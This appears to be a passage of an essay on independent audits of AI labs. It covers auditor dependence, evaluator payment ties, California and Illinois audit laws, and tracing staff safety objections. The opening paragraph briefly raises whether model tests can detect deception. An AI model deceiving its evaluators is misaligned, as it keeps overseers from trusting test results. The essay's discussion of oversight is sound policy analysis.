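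Anthropic's older safety policy promised an outside review about once a year, but only of whether the company had followed its procedures, not of whether they worked. An auditor could have confirmed that staff completed every report on a model without asking whether the tests in those reports could detect deception. Similarly, surgical teams in Ontario may have completed their checklists as a formality.

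Evaluators may also lack the time to do much more. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that the investigators of the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the admission comes from the investigators' own report.

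The other objection is that auditors come to depend on the companies they audit, as they did in Gujarat. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other services to it. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling many such services to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect the auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, along with public disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts, and a waiting period for people who move between labs and auditors.

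Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work as an evaluator, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has published an open letter arguing against such ties. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its review, which helps keep it independent, but OpenAI still had to approve the people Transluce sent. An unpaid evaluator may also depend on a lab for the access it needs to do the evaluation.

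Legislators could remove some of this dependence. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety policies and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation. Illinois's SB 315 goes further and requires independent audits. Obeying an audit law doesn't show that a lab is sincere, because a careless lab has to obey it too. In the invented example, the outsider's estimate would stay at 50% until the auditor reported. The value of the law would then depend on who chooses the auditor, whether she can speak to staff privately, and whether she judges the company's safety or only its compliance with a policy it wrote itself.

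An auditor with those powers could trace what happened to 20 safety objections that staff had raised in the past year, choosing them herself from the company's messages and meeting notes. She wouldn't need to measure how worried anyone is. If managers had answered most of the objections with evidence and changed some decisions, outsiders would have good reason to think that staff concern affects what the lab does. The record could also be useful if the company lied to her. FirstEnergy had described its inspections of the reactor lid to the NRC in writing, so prosecutors could later compare those descriptions with the hole in the lid.
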